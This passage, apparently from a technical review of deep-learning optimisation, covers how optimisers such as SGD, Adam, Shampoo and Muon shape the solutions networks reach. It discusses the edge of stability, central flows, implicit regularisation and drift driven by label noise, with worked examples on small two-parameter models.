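A more careful comparison used artificial data with one simple feature and one complex one, and measured both optimisers at the same training loss. Test accuracy was 89.6 per cent with SGD and 97.9 per cent with Adam. With three other methods of initialising the weights, the gap shrank from about eight percentage points to between two and three, so the optimiser's effect depended strongly on the initialisation. All the networks were small by current standards, and the larger ones had already been pretrained with some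 other optimiser setting.

### Forgetting and the rank of representations

Optimisers can also affect what a network keeps when it learns something new. Pascanu and colleagues argue that updates which treat each weight separately tend to overshoot and then correct, which disturbs more of the network than necessary. Shampoo should avoid some of that movement, and if it does, its representations should occupy fewer dimensions and leave more room for later tasks.

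They tested this on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Networks with one hidden layer learned three versions of the dataset in sequence, each with its pixels scrambled in a different order. In each of ten random repetitions, SGD, AdamW and Shampoo started from identical weights, and each used its own tuned settings. After the third version, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy over all three. In a network with 100 hidden units, Shampoo's representations also had a lower effective rank, meaning their variation was concentrated in fewer directions.

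In another experiment, a network was trained on the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through the images of each pair. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, it kept some of its accuracy on the earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't close the gap, so overly large steps alone don't explain Adam's forgetting.

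Pascanu and colleagues call these examples closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution. The networks are tiny, and in the scrambled-pixel test the researchers used test error to decide when to stop training on each task. The experiments show both less forgetting and lower rank under Shampoo, but they don't establish that the lower rank reduced the forgetting.

### Equal error, different functions

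In the experiments on spurious features and forgetting, one optimiser usually scored better than another. *Same Error, Different Function* studied a case where the scores barely differ. It trained four types of network to forecast the next-day volatility of S&P 500 stocks, using SGD, Adam and Muon. Each of the twelve combinations was run with 13 seeds and had its own tuned learning rate and weight decay. The test set had 564,795 observations.

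Of the 66 possible comparisons between combinations, 59 showed no statistically detectable difference in test error, but this does not show that the errors were equal. Only 31 comparisons passed a direct test for equality within a margin of 0.005, on errors of about 0.58. None of the networks beat the best linear model, which suggests that the data contained little more for them to learn.

The researchers then compared the models' predictions. For the simplest network type, the typical distance between an Adam model and a Muon model was 0.054. Two Adam models trained from different seeds were 0.040 apart, and two Muon models were 0.012 apart, so changing the optimiser changed the function more than changing the seed did. The distance between models trained with different optimisers was 2.08 times the average distance between models trained with the same optimiser for this network, but only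 1.13 times for transformers.

A stricter test removed the effect of the seed by training every combination from the same three starting points with the same order of data, for 36 runs in all. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the models from two optimisers were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than repeated runs of either optimiser alone. The exception was Adam against Muon in transformers. Predictions differed by 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error, while error sizes differed by less than 0.7 per cent.

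These differences matter if someone acts on the forecasts. The researchers used the forecasts to rank stocks and build portfolios. Before trading costs, two of the simplest networks gave nearly the same return for the risk taken, but one required replacing 16.3 per cent of the portfolio each day and the other 10.5 per cent. Part of this difference may come from the separately tuned settings rather than the update rules. No optimiser had the same effect in every type of network. SGD led to the least trading in two types, and Muon did in the simplest.

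## The effect of finite step sizes

Much of the theory of gradient descent is about gradient flow, the smooth path the weights would follow if the steps were infinitely small. Gradient flow changes direction continuously with the gradient, whereas gradient descent calculates the gradient once per step and moves in a straight line until the next. The two paths stay close when the steps are small, but large steps can carry the weights across a valley in the loss, and training can end at a different minimiser.

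### The stability limit

How large a step can safely be depends on the curvature of the loss. Take a single weight $x$ with loss $Sx^2/2$. The curvature is $S$ and the gradient is $Sx$, so one step gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta S)\, x_t$$

Suppose $\eta = 0.1$. If $S = 5$, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $0.5$. If $S = 15$, the factor is $-0.5$, so the weight jumps across the minimum at every step but still gets closer. If $S = 25$, the factor is $-1.5$ and each jump is larger than the last. The boundary is at $S = 2/\eta = 20$, where the factor is $-1$.

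Close to a minimiser, a smooth loss is approximately quadratic, and the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Gradient descent with a fixed step size therefore cannot settle at a minimiser with sharpness above $2/\eta$, unless a step lands exactly on it. The usual form of momentum raises this limit to $(2 + 2\beta)/\eta$, or $3.8/\eta$ when $\beta = 0.9$ (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021, *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*).

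Model A has sharpness 5 everywhere, so any step size below 0.4 is stable, and all of these step sizes lead to the same end point from a given start. In Model B, sharpness varies between minimisers, so a given step size can rule out some minimisers but not others.

### Model B with large steps

Gradient flow from $(2, 0.1)$ takes Model B to a minimiser with sharpness 4.46. Gradient descent with $\eta = 0.5$ can't settle there, because the sharpness limit for that step size is 4. Near that point, each step would cross the curve $uv = 1$ and land about 1.23 times as far away on the other side.

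The update rule for Model B is

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \eta\,(1 - u_tv_t)\,v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + \eta\,(1 - u_tv_t)\,u_t$$

At the start $uv = 0.2$, so the error $1 - uv$ is 0.8. The first step raises $u$ by $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.04$ and $v$ by $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 2 = 0.8$. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Step | u | v | uv | Loss | u² − v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 3.99 |
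| 1 | 2.040 | 0.900 | 1.836 | 0.349 | 3.35 |
| 2 | 1.664 | 0.047 | 0.079 | 0.424 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 1.686 | 0.814 | 1.372 | 0.069 | 2.18 |
| 4 | 1.534 | 0.501 | 0.768 | 0.027 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 1.592 | 0.679 | 1.080 | 0.003 | 2.08 |
| Limit | 1.573 | 0.636 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2.07 |

The loss rises at each of the first two steps because the weights overshoot the curve. The overshoots then shrink, and the weights settle near $(1.57, 0.64)$, where the sharpness is 2.88.

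The last column explains why the run ends at a flatter point. Gradient flow keeps $u^2 - v^2$ constant, but a finite step changes it:

$$u_{t+1}^2 - v_{t+1}^2 = \left(1 - \eta^2 (1 - u_tv_t)^2\right)\left(u_t^2 - v_t^2\right)$$

As long as $\eta\,|1 - uv|$ is below 1, every step brings the two weights closer in size by shrinking $D = |u^2 - v^2|$, and the effect grows with the square of the error. The sharpness at a minimiser is $\sqrt{D^2 + 4}$, so a smaller $D$ means a flatter minimiser. The three steps with the largest errors reduce $D$ from 3.99 to 2.18, and the later steps hardly change it.

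The final sharpness of 2.88 is well below the limit of 4. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that simple problems such as matrix factorisation often end with a gap like this, while neural networks usually end just below $2/\eta$. Model B is the smallest possible matrix factorisation. It also starts above the limit, with sharpness 4.09. Neural networks that start above the limit sometimes also jump to a flatter region instead of diverging, which researchers call a catapult.

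Not even all two-parameter examples show the gap. *Rod Flow* (2026) uses the loss $\sqrt{1 + (xy)^2}$, whose minima lie along the axes and become sharper farther from the origin. On this loss, gradient descent bounces until the sharpness has fallen to $2/\eta$, while gradient flow converges to the nearby minimum however sharp it is.

### Small steps and backward error analysis

Finite steps also have a small effect well inside the stability limit. Backward error analysis, a technique from numerical mathematics, describes this effect by finding a slightly different smooth flow that matches the discrete steps more closely. Barrett and Dherin (2020) applied it to gradient descent in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*.

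Suppose gradient flow starts at $w$ and runs for a time $\eta$. With $H$ for the Hessian, a Taylor expansion gives its new position as

$$w - \eta \nabla L + \frac{\eta^2}{2} H \nabla L + \dots$$

Gradient descent moves to $w - \eta \nabla L$, so it misses the last term. By the chain rule, $H\nabla L$ is half the gradient of $\lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$. Subtracting the missing term is therefore the same, to this order, as following gradient flow on a modified loss:

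$$\tilde L(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4} \lVert \nabla L(w) \rVert^2$$

The extra term reduces the error in one step from order $\eta^2$ to order $\eta^3$. It penalises regions where the gradient is large, and the penalty grows with the step size. The term vanishes at every minimiser of $L$, where the gradient is zero, so it doesn't remove any minimiser or help training escape from one. It can only change the path training takes, which can lead to a different minimiser if the model has many.

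Barrett and Dherin's own two-parameter example is Model B when the input and target are both 1. The squared gradient norm is then $(1 - uv)^2(u^2 + v^2)$, so the penalty pushes towards smaller weights, and in this model smaller weights mean lower sharpness. We can compare the final sharpness from $(2, 0.1)$ under the original flow, the modified flow and gradient descent itself:

| η | Limit 2/η | Gradient flow | Modified flow | Gradient descent |
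|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 4.46 | 4.44 | 4.43 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.46 | 4.39 | 2.88 |

At $\eta = 0.1$ the modified flow accounts for about two thirds of a very small difference. At $\eta = 0.5$ it ends at a minimiser where gradient descent can't stay.

Barrett and Dherin also trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Larger learning rates led to flatter solutions with higher test accuracy. Since the learning rate can affect accuracy in other ways, they added the gradient penalty to the loss explicitly, and this improved accuracy too.

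*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to minibatch training by averaging the result of one pass through the data over all orders of the minibatches. The penalty becomes $\eta/4$ times the average squared norm of the minibatch gradients. That average equals the squared norm of the full gradient plus the variance of the minibatch gradients, so the modified loss also penalises this variance.

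### The correction for Adam

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derived the corresponding correction for Adam. For full-batch training, when $\epsilon$ is negligible compared with the gradients, Adam approximately follows a sign-descent flow on

$$\tilde L(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{2}\left(\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} - \frac{1+\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}\right) \lVert \nabla L(w) \rVert_1$$

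where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the components. The sign of the correction depends on which of Adam's two averages has the longer memory. With the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the bracket is $19 - 1999 = -1980$. The penalty is negative, so it favours steep regions where the penalty for gradient descent disfavours them.

The sign of this effect comes from Adam's two averages. When a parameter's gradient is shrinking, old gradients make the momentum average $\hat m_t$ too large, which speeds the parameter up, and make $\sqrt{\hat s_t}$ too large, which slows it down. The slowing is stronger because $\hat s_t$ averages over a window about a hundred times longer. Adam therefore moves less than sign descent would in directions where gradients are shrinking.

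Late in training, gradients can become small compared with $\epsilon$ (or with $\sqrt\epsilon$ in Cattaneo and colleagues' version, which puts $\epsilon$ inside the square root). The term with $\beta_2$ then cancels, and Adam penalises the squared gradient norm, as gradient descent with momentum does.

The theorem holds $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ fixed while $\eta$ goes to zero. At the usual settings with $\eta = 0.001$, the coefficient of the gradient norm is about $-0.99$. This is not a small correction, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. In full-batch experiments on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of network, Cattaneo and colleagues found that settings with a stronger predicted effect did worse on test images. They suggest this as one possible reason some studies found that adaptive optimisers generalise worse than SGD.

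### The edge of stability

Theory needs more than the corrections above because step sizes are not always small enough. The sharpness of a neural network changes during training and usually reaches the stability limit. Cohen and colleagues measured this in 2021 with full-batch gradient descent, which avoids the complication of minibatch noise.

"Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability" (Cohen et al., 2021) reports that in full-batch gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the training loss Hessian) tends to keep rising while it is below $2/\eta$, which the paper calls progressive sharpening. Once the sharpness reaches $2/\eta$, it stops rising and hovers at or just above that value, a regime the paper calls the edge of stability. In this regime, the loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer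 periods.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and was trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With $\eta = 0.01$, the limit on sharpness is 200. After the sharpness crossed this limit, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the oscillations grew just as they would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later, they were large enough to make the loss spike. A quadratic loss would have kept diverging, but here the loss came down again.

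In another run, they trained with a step size of 2/200 until the network was at the edge of stability, then cut the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. The larger step size had been holding the sharpness down, so the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only when training was back at the edge.

Engineers could avoid the edge with smaller steps, but training would take far more of them. For VGG, a standard image network, gradient flow raised the sharpness from 6.3 to 2227.6. To remain stable throughout, training would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With $\eta = 0.16$, where the sharpness limit is 12.5, training took 329 steps.

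The same pattern appeared in a transformer trained on text and in networks with different activation functions. It was weaker in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the loss used for classification and language modelling, the sharpness usually fell at the end of training.

### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the oscillations don't cause divergence, building on earlier work by Damian. Suppose the weights oscillate around a point $\bar w$ along the sharpest direction $v$, with displacement $x$. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

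$$\nabla L(\bar w + xv) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S(\bar w)\,v + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\, \nabla S(\bar w)$$

where $S$ is the sharpness. The middle term drives the oscillation. It changes sign with $x$, so it cancels over time. The last term depends on $x^2$ and does not cancel, so every step also moves the weights a little towards lower sharpness. When the oscillations grow, this effect gets stronger until the sharpness falls below $2/\eta$, and then the oscillations die down. In Model B, the shrinking of $u^2 - v^2$ with the square of the error has the same effect.

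The exact oscillations are hard to analyse and often chaotic, particularly when several eigenvalues reach the limit together. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe only the averaged path, which they call the central flow. When one eigenvalue is at the limit and would otherwise keep rising, the flow is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\, \nabla S(w)\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = -\frac{2\,\nabla S(w) \cdot \nabla L(w)}{\lVert \nabla S(w) \rVert^2}$$

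Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the oscillations, which we find by requiring the sharpness to stay exactly at $2/\eta$. The central flow is thus gradient flow confined to regions where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. A larger learning rate moves the weights faster and confines them to a smaller region.

In a vision transformer trained with $\eta = 0.01$, the sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached 200 at around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights throughout, while gradient flow drifted away. The central flow also predicted the averaged loss curve and the average squared size of the oscillations in each unstable direction.

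Cohen and colleagues tested the method on six networks. They trained a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10, and an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model to sort short sequences. All six were small because calculating the central flow takes much more computation than ordinary training. The flow's predictions were less accurate at large learning rates, with ReLU activations and with cross-entropy loss.

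They also compared Barrett and Dherin's modified flow with real training. It was slightly more accurate than gradient flow in the stable phase but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient flow and gradient descent arises. Barrett and Dherin had thought their approximation would cover much of the usual range of learning rates. For full-batch training, the direct comparison of paths is stronger evidence than that expectation, and it favours the central flow.

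The original derivation of the central flow was informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives it as the formal limit of gradient descent in a particular regime. When a network first reaches the edge, its sharpness overshoots $2/\eta$ and then oscillates around it before settling. The central flow averages this away, but *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the overshoot by using a separate equation for the size of the weights' oscillations.

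### Adam and minibatches at the edge

Adam's stability depends on a different quantity because each parameter has its own step size. Cohen and colleagues analysed RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. They define the effective sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after multiplying each row by the corresponding parameter's step size, $\eta/\sqrt{s_t}$. Under RMSProp, the effective sharpness hovers around its stability limit of 2, just as the sharpness hovers around $2/\eta$ under gradient descent.

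Oscillations hold the effective sharpness down in two ways. They reduce the curvature, as they do in gradient descent, and they enlarge the gradients, which raises $s_t$ and shortens the steps. In a simplified RMSProp with one step size for all parameters, the actual step size at the edge averages $2/S(w)$, the largest stable value, whatever learning rate the engineer chose. The learning rate instead controls how strongly the oscillations push towards flatter regions. A higher learning rate can slow progress at first and speed it up later, once the weights reach a region where longer steps are stable.

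Cattaneo and colleagues' finding that Adam favours steep regions seems to conflict with this, but they studied the limit of small steps, where these oscillations don't occur. Also, the edge of stability limits only the effective sharpness, so the ordinary sharpness can still rise if Adam's steps for the sharpest parameters get shorter.

Momentum raises the limit. If Adam's denominators change slowly, the momentum formula gives a limit of $(2 + 2\beta_1)/(1 - \beta_1)$ on the effective sharpness, which is 38 for $\beta_1 = 0.9$. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derived central flows for gradient descent with momentum, Adam and AdamW. In an experiment with AdamW on a small fully connected network, the central flow tracked the real weights more accurately than a smooth flow without oscillations.

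Minibatch training has no equally precise account. When Cohen and colleagues trained with SGD in 2021, the sharpness did not always settle, and they couldn't predict its level from the step size and batch size, though larger steps and smaller batches did lead to lower sharpness. Andreyev and Beneventano have since proposed an "edge of stochastic stability" for SGD, and a 2026 follow-up covers momentum. But the central flow may not carry over to minibatch training, because minibatch noise sends different runs along different paths, and they may not all oscillate around a single smooth curve.

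### Do flatter minimisers generalise better?

All of these results describe the curvature along the training path. We can learn from them about a network's behaviour on new inputs only if curvature is reliably linked to that behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

Huang and Deng (2027), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review the dispute and lean towards flat minimisers. If the loss barely changes when the weights do, the network doesn't depend on very precise weights, and in that sense it is simpler. PAC-Bayes theory turns this into a bound on the error on new data for weights drawn at random from a distribution around the trained ones. The bound is tighter when that distribution can be wide without raising the training loss. The practical evidence includes sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that grew out of this idea and looks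 for weights whose neighbours also have low loss, and Barrett and Dherin's explicit penalty, which improved test accuracy.

The main objection is that sharpness depends on how the network represents a function. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks can make the curvature arbitrarily large without changing any output. In Model B, all minimisers compute the same function, so sharpness cannot explain behaviour on new inputs.

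Huang and Deng respond by measuring the volume of low-loss weights around a solution, which physicists call local entropy. But rescaling also affects this volume if we measure it in a ball of fixed size. In Model B, the band of weights with nearly zero loss is about seven times narrower at $(10, 0.1)$ than at $(1, 1)$.

The objection shows that flatness alone can't determine how well a network generalises. Flatness could still correlate with generalisation among the networks that training produces, since ordinary starting weights rarely lead to such lopsided solutions. The evidence for that correlation is mixed. Cattaneo and colleagues call the connection "not clear-cut", although their own results fit it. The 2021 paper on the edge of stability doesn't claim that sharpness affects generalisation. And when a larger learning rate makes a network both flatter and more accurate, the flatness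 may not be the cause of the improved accuracy.

Most of this evidence also concerns average accuracy on test data similar to the training data. Networks with the same accuracy on such data can still behave differently on less familiar inputs, and sharpness may not distinguish between them. For example, every minimiser of Model A has sharpness 5, but a minimiser's prediction at $(0, 1)$ can be any real number.

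## The effect of minibatch noise

Most results on step size assume that every gradient is computed on the full dataset. Ordinary training uses minibatches, which add noise to the gradient. The noise averages to zero, but part of its effect depends on its square, and that part doesn't cancel over many steps. In some models, this remaining effect steadily moves the weights towards flatter or simpler solutions long after the loss has stopped falling. Researchers disagree about how much the noise matters in large networks.

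### Noise covariance and batch size

Let $g_i(w)$ be the gradient on example $i$ and $g(w)$ the average over all $n$ examples. The noise covariance is the matrix

$$\Sigma(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(g_i(w) - g(w)\big)\big(g_i(w) - g(w)\big)^\top$$

The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the variances of the noise in each parameter's gradient, and the other entries measure how the errors for two parameters vary together. For a batch of $b$ independently drawn examples, the covariance is $\Sigma/b$, so a batch four times as large halves the typical error. If the examples in each batch are drawn without repeats from a fixed dataset of $n$ examples, the covariance is also multiplied by about $1 - b/n$, according to *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, 2026), so the noise disappears when the batch is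 the whole dataset.

The two gradients that illustrated Adam's dependence on batch size, $(3, 3)$ and $(1, -1)$, differ from their average by $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$. The covariance is therefore

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 5 and 0. All the noise lies along $(1, 2)$, and there is none in the perpendicular direction.

Noise in real networks is also larger in some directions than in others. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) compared the covariance matrix of the noise with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to changes in the parameters. In small image classifiers, the two matrices had nearly the same shape, so the noise was largest in the directions that affect predictions most. However, the ratio between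 the matrices was not the constant that the theory assumed.

The noise also depends on the network's parameters. Under squared error, if a network fits every training example exactly, each $g_i$ is zero, so the noise is zero too.

### SGD as a stochastic differential equation

Researchers often replace SGD's separate steps with a continuous random path. The random part of one step has covariance $\eta^2 \Sigma / b$. If we count time as $t = \eta k$ after $k$ steps, one unit of time contains $1/\eta$ steps, and their independent errors add up to a covariance of $\eta\Sigma/b$. This gives the equation

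$$dw = -\nabla L(w)\, dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{b}\, \Sigma(w)}\; dW_t$$

where $W_t$ is Brownian motion, a continuous path with independent Gaussian increments. Without the second term this is gradient flow. The learning rate and the batch size enter only through the ratio $\eta/b$, so doubling both should make no difference.

The equation assumes small steps, errors that are independent from one step to the next, and sums of errors that are close to Gaussian. The last assumption fails if the noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a Gaussian distribution. A few unusual examples could then cause most of the movement. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the noise doesn't have heavy tails, and names them as a subject for further work.

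Even under these assumptions, the equation is useful only as an approximation of SGD for steps that are small but not infinitely small. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman point out that at a fixed batch size the noise term shrinks along with $\eta$, so SGD's path approaches ordinary gradient flow rather than the equation. In one of Corlouer and colleagues' experiments, the equation reproduced the stages of learning but not their timing. SGD took about 200 units of time to learn everything, while a simulation of the equation took about 30.

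To simplify the analysis, researchers often assume that minibatch noise is Gaussian, with the same strength at every setting of the weights and in every direction. Under this assumption, the long-run distribution of the weights has a simple formula, but Huang and Deng note that the formula need not hold for SGD's actual noise.

### Model B with noisy labels

Model B has only one training example, so it has no minibatch noise. To study noise in it, we can add label noise, a fresh random error $\varepsilon$ in the target at every step, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $r = 1 + \varepsilon - uv$ be the residual, the gap between the noisy target and the prediction. The exact formula for the change in the imbalance $u^2 - v^2$ still holds with $r$ in place of $1 - uv$, so each step multiplies the imbalance by $1 - \eta^2 r^2$. Residuals of either sign therefore shrink the imbalance,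 as long as $\eta |r|$ is not too large. Without label noise, the shrinking stops as the weights approach the curve $uv = 1$, because $r$ goes to zero. Label noise keeps $r$ varying, so the weights drift along the curve towards $(1, 1)$, the flattest minimiser.

Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. If we ignore the fluctuations of $uv$ around 1, each step multiplies the imbalance by $1 - 0.01 \times 0.25 = 0.9975$ on average, so it halves in about 280 steps. The table starts where gradient descent from $(2, 0.1)$ converges without label noise.

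| Steps with label noise | u | v | u² − v² | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.05 | 0.49 | 3.95 | 4.43 |
| 280 | 1.54 | 0.65 | 1.96 | 2.80 |
| 560 | 1.26 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 2.22 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 2.03 |
| 2,000 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 2.00 |

The label noise also makes $uv$ fluctuate, which increases the residuals. Near the curve, the average of $r^2$ is about $2\sigma^2/(2 - \eta S)$, where $S = u^2 + v^2$ is the sharpness. The drift is therefore faster than it would be if the average were $\sigma^2$, by about 28 per cent at the start of the table and 11 per cent near $(1, 1)$.

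Ordinary minibatch noise has a weaker effect. Suppose Model B is trained on two examples, with inputs 1 and 2 and correct targets 1 and 2. Using one example per step shrinks the imbalance by an average fraction of $8.5\,\eta^2(1 - uv)^2$ each step, compared with $6.25\,\eta^2(1 - uv)^2$ for the full batch. The noise speeds up the shrinking while there is still an error to correct, but both fractions are zero on the curve.

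Model A doesn't drift even with label noise, because its gradients are always perpendicular to the line of solutions. All points on that line are equally flat.

### Drift along the set of minimisers

The same drift occurs in larger networks. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) explains it by separating fast movement across a valley of minimisers from slow movement along it. Noise pushes the weights up the sides of the valley and the gradient pulls them back, so they fluctuate around the bottom. As with the oscillations at the edge of stability, the average gradient over these fluctuations contains a term that pushes the weights towards lower curvature. Nothing opposes this push along the valley, so its effect accumulates.

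The drift per step is proportional to $\eta^2$, so a substantial change takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps. In Model B, lowering $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the halving time from 280 steps to about 2.8 million. Noise could also move the weights from one valley to another, but Li, Wang and Arora note that at low learning rates this should take a number of steps exponential in $1/\eta$.

With label noise and squared error, the variance of the noise along each curved direction is proportional to the curvature. Directions with more curvature get more noise but also a stronger pull back, so with small steps the fluctuations have the same variance in every curved direction. The drift then lowers the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. In Model B the trace equals the sharpness because only one eigenvalue is nonzero.

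Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved the first general result of this kind. Among the parameter settings with zero training error, they showed, SGD with label noise is attracted to those that locally minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \nabla_w f_w(x_i) \rVert^2$$

At zero error, this equals the trace of the Hessian of half the squared error. It is small when slight changes to the weights hardly alter the outputs on the training examples.

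In one experiment, small ReLU networks were trained to fit twelve points on a line graph. Without label noise, runs from different random starting weights fitted all the points but produced different curves between them, whereas runs with label noise reached similar, simpler curves. In another experiment, the task was to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. SGD quickly fitted the measurements with or without label noise, but it recovered the matrix only with label noise, and this took much longer.

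This first theorem covered only small movements near a minimiser. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, followed the drift further. They proved that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of

$$L(w) + \lambda R(w), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{b}, \qquad R(w) = -\frac{1}{2\eta}\, \mathrm{tr} \log\!\left(I - \frac{\eta}{2} H(w)\right)$$

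where $H$ is the Hessian. For small $\eta$, $R$ is a quarter of the trace. For larger $\eta$, it penalises large eigenvalues disproportionately, and the extra factor for an eigenvalue $S$ is $2/(2 - \eta S)$, the same one that sped up the drift in Model B. The proof assumes a smooth model, a learning rate below the stability limit and a start close to zero loss.

To test this, Damian and colleagues started image classifiers from poor solutions. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent until it fitted the training images, which gave a test accuracy of 76 per cent. They made another memorise random labels before fitting the training images, which gave 48 per cent. They then continued training both with a fifth of the labels randomly changed at each step. The first network's test accuracy rose to the level of ordinary SGD, and the second's rose to within one percentage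 point of that level. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, fell as accuracy rose. This is good evidence that label noise can move a real network far from a bad solution, but it doesn't establish that lower curvature caused the better accuracy.

Li, Wang and Arora's theorem allows any noise covariance and describes the full movement of the weights over $1/\eta^2$ steps in the limit of small $\eta$. It assumes that the minimisers form a smooth surface. Noise with a component along this surface makes the weights wander randomly as well as drift. Label noise has no such component, so the drift is deterministic. For other kinds of noise, there may be no fixed quantity that training lowers. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever.

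### When the drift changes the function

In Model B the drift changes the weights but not the function. A small change to Model A produces a model in which it changes both. Suppose an engineer writes its weights as squares, $w_1 = a_1^2$ and $w_2 = a_2^2$, and trains $a_1$ and $a_2$. The solutions still satisfy $2w_1 + w_2 = 1$, but the trace of the Hessian is now

$$16a_1^2 + 4a_2^2 = 16w_1 + 4w_2$$

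On the line of solutions this equals $4 + 8w_1$, which is lowest when $w_1 = 0$. SGD with label noise therefore drifts to $(0, 1)$.

Without noise, gradient descent with very small steps behaves like the rule that multiplies each gradient component by the size of the weight. That rule took the weights from $(0.01, 0.01)$ to about $(0.47, 0.07)$, so the model nearly ignores the second feature. Label noise would then slowly change the weights until the model ignores the first feature instead. The prediction on the new input $(0, 1)$ would change from 0.07 to 1, although the model fits the training example equally well before and after.

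A diagonal linear network is a linear model whose weights are built from squares or products of the trained parameters. Li, Wang and Arora proved that label noise favours sparse solutions in these networks. If only $\kappa$ of $d$ true weights are nonzero, SGD with label noise can recover them from on the order of $\kappa \log d$ examples, whatever the starting weights. Gradient descent without noise needs a number of examples proportional to $d$ if it starts in the kernel regime, where the initial weights are so large that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features.

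Noise has less of an advantage when the starting weights are small, because gradient descent without noise then also favours sparse solutions, as Li, Wang and Arora acknowledge. In their theorem, label noise makes this preference independent of the starting weights.

### Adam lowers a different measure of sharpness

Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, extended this analysis to Adam. Near a minimiser the gradient is almost entirely noise, so Adam's average squared gradient for parameter $j$ measures the variance of that noise. Under label noise, this variance is proportional to $H_{jj}$, the corresponding diagonal entry of the Hessian. Adam divides by its square root, and the drift changes from the gradient of $\sum_j H_{jj}$ to

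$$\sum_j \frac{\nabla H_{jj}}{\sqrt{H_{jj}}} = 2\,\nabla \sum_j \sqrt{H_{jj}}$$

Adam therefore lowers the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries, while SGD lowers the sum of the entries themselves. In Model B, Adam's measure is $|u| + |v|$, which is also lowest at $(1, 1)$. In Model A with squared weights, the two measures differ:

| Solution (w₁, w₂) | Prediction at (0, 1) | SGD's measure | Adam's measure |
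|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0) | 0 | 8.00 | 2.83 |
| (0.47, 0.07) | 0.07 | 7.73 | 3.25 |
| (0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 | 6.67 | 3.46 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

SGD's measure falls all the way down the table, while Adam's is highest at $(1/3, 1/3)$ and falls towards both ends. From $(0.47, 0.07)$, a drift that lowers Adam's measure would lead to $(0.5, 0)$, whereas one that lowers SGD's would lead to $(0, 1)$. Both solutions are sparse, but they use different features.

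Li, Wen and Lyu tested the prediction on a diagonal network with 10,000 features, of which 50 mattered. Adam's test loss dropped sharply to near zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as they added data. They then tried recovering a low-rank matrix by matrix factorisation, and Adam ended with a lower value of its own measure, a higher trace and a higher test error than SGD. Adam's measure depends on the choice of coordinates, which suits a problem where individual weights should be zero but not one where a matrix should have low rank.

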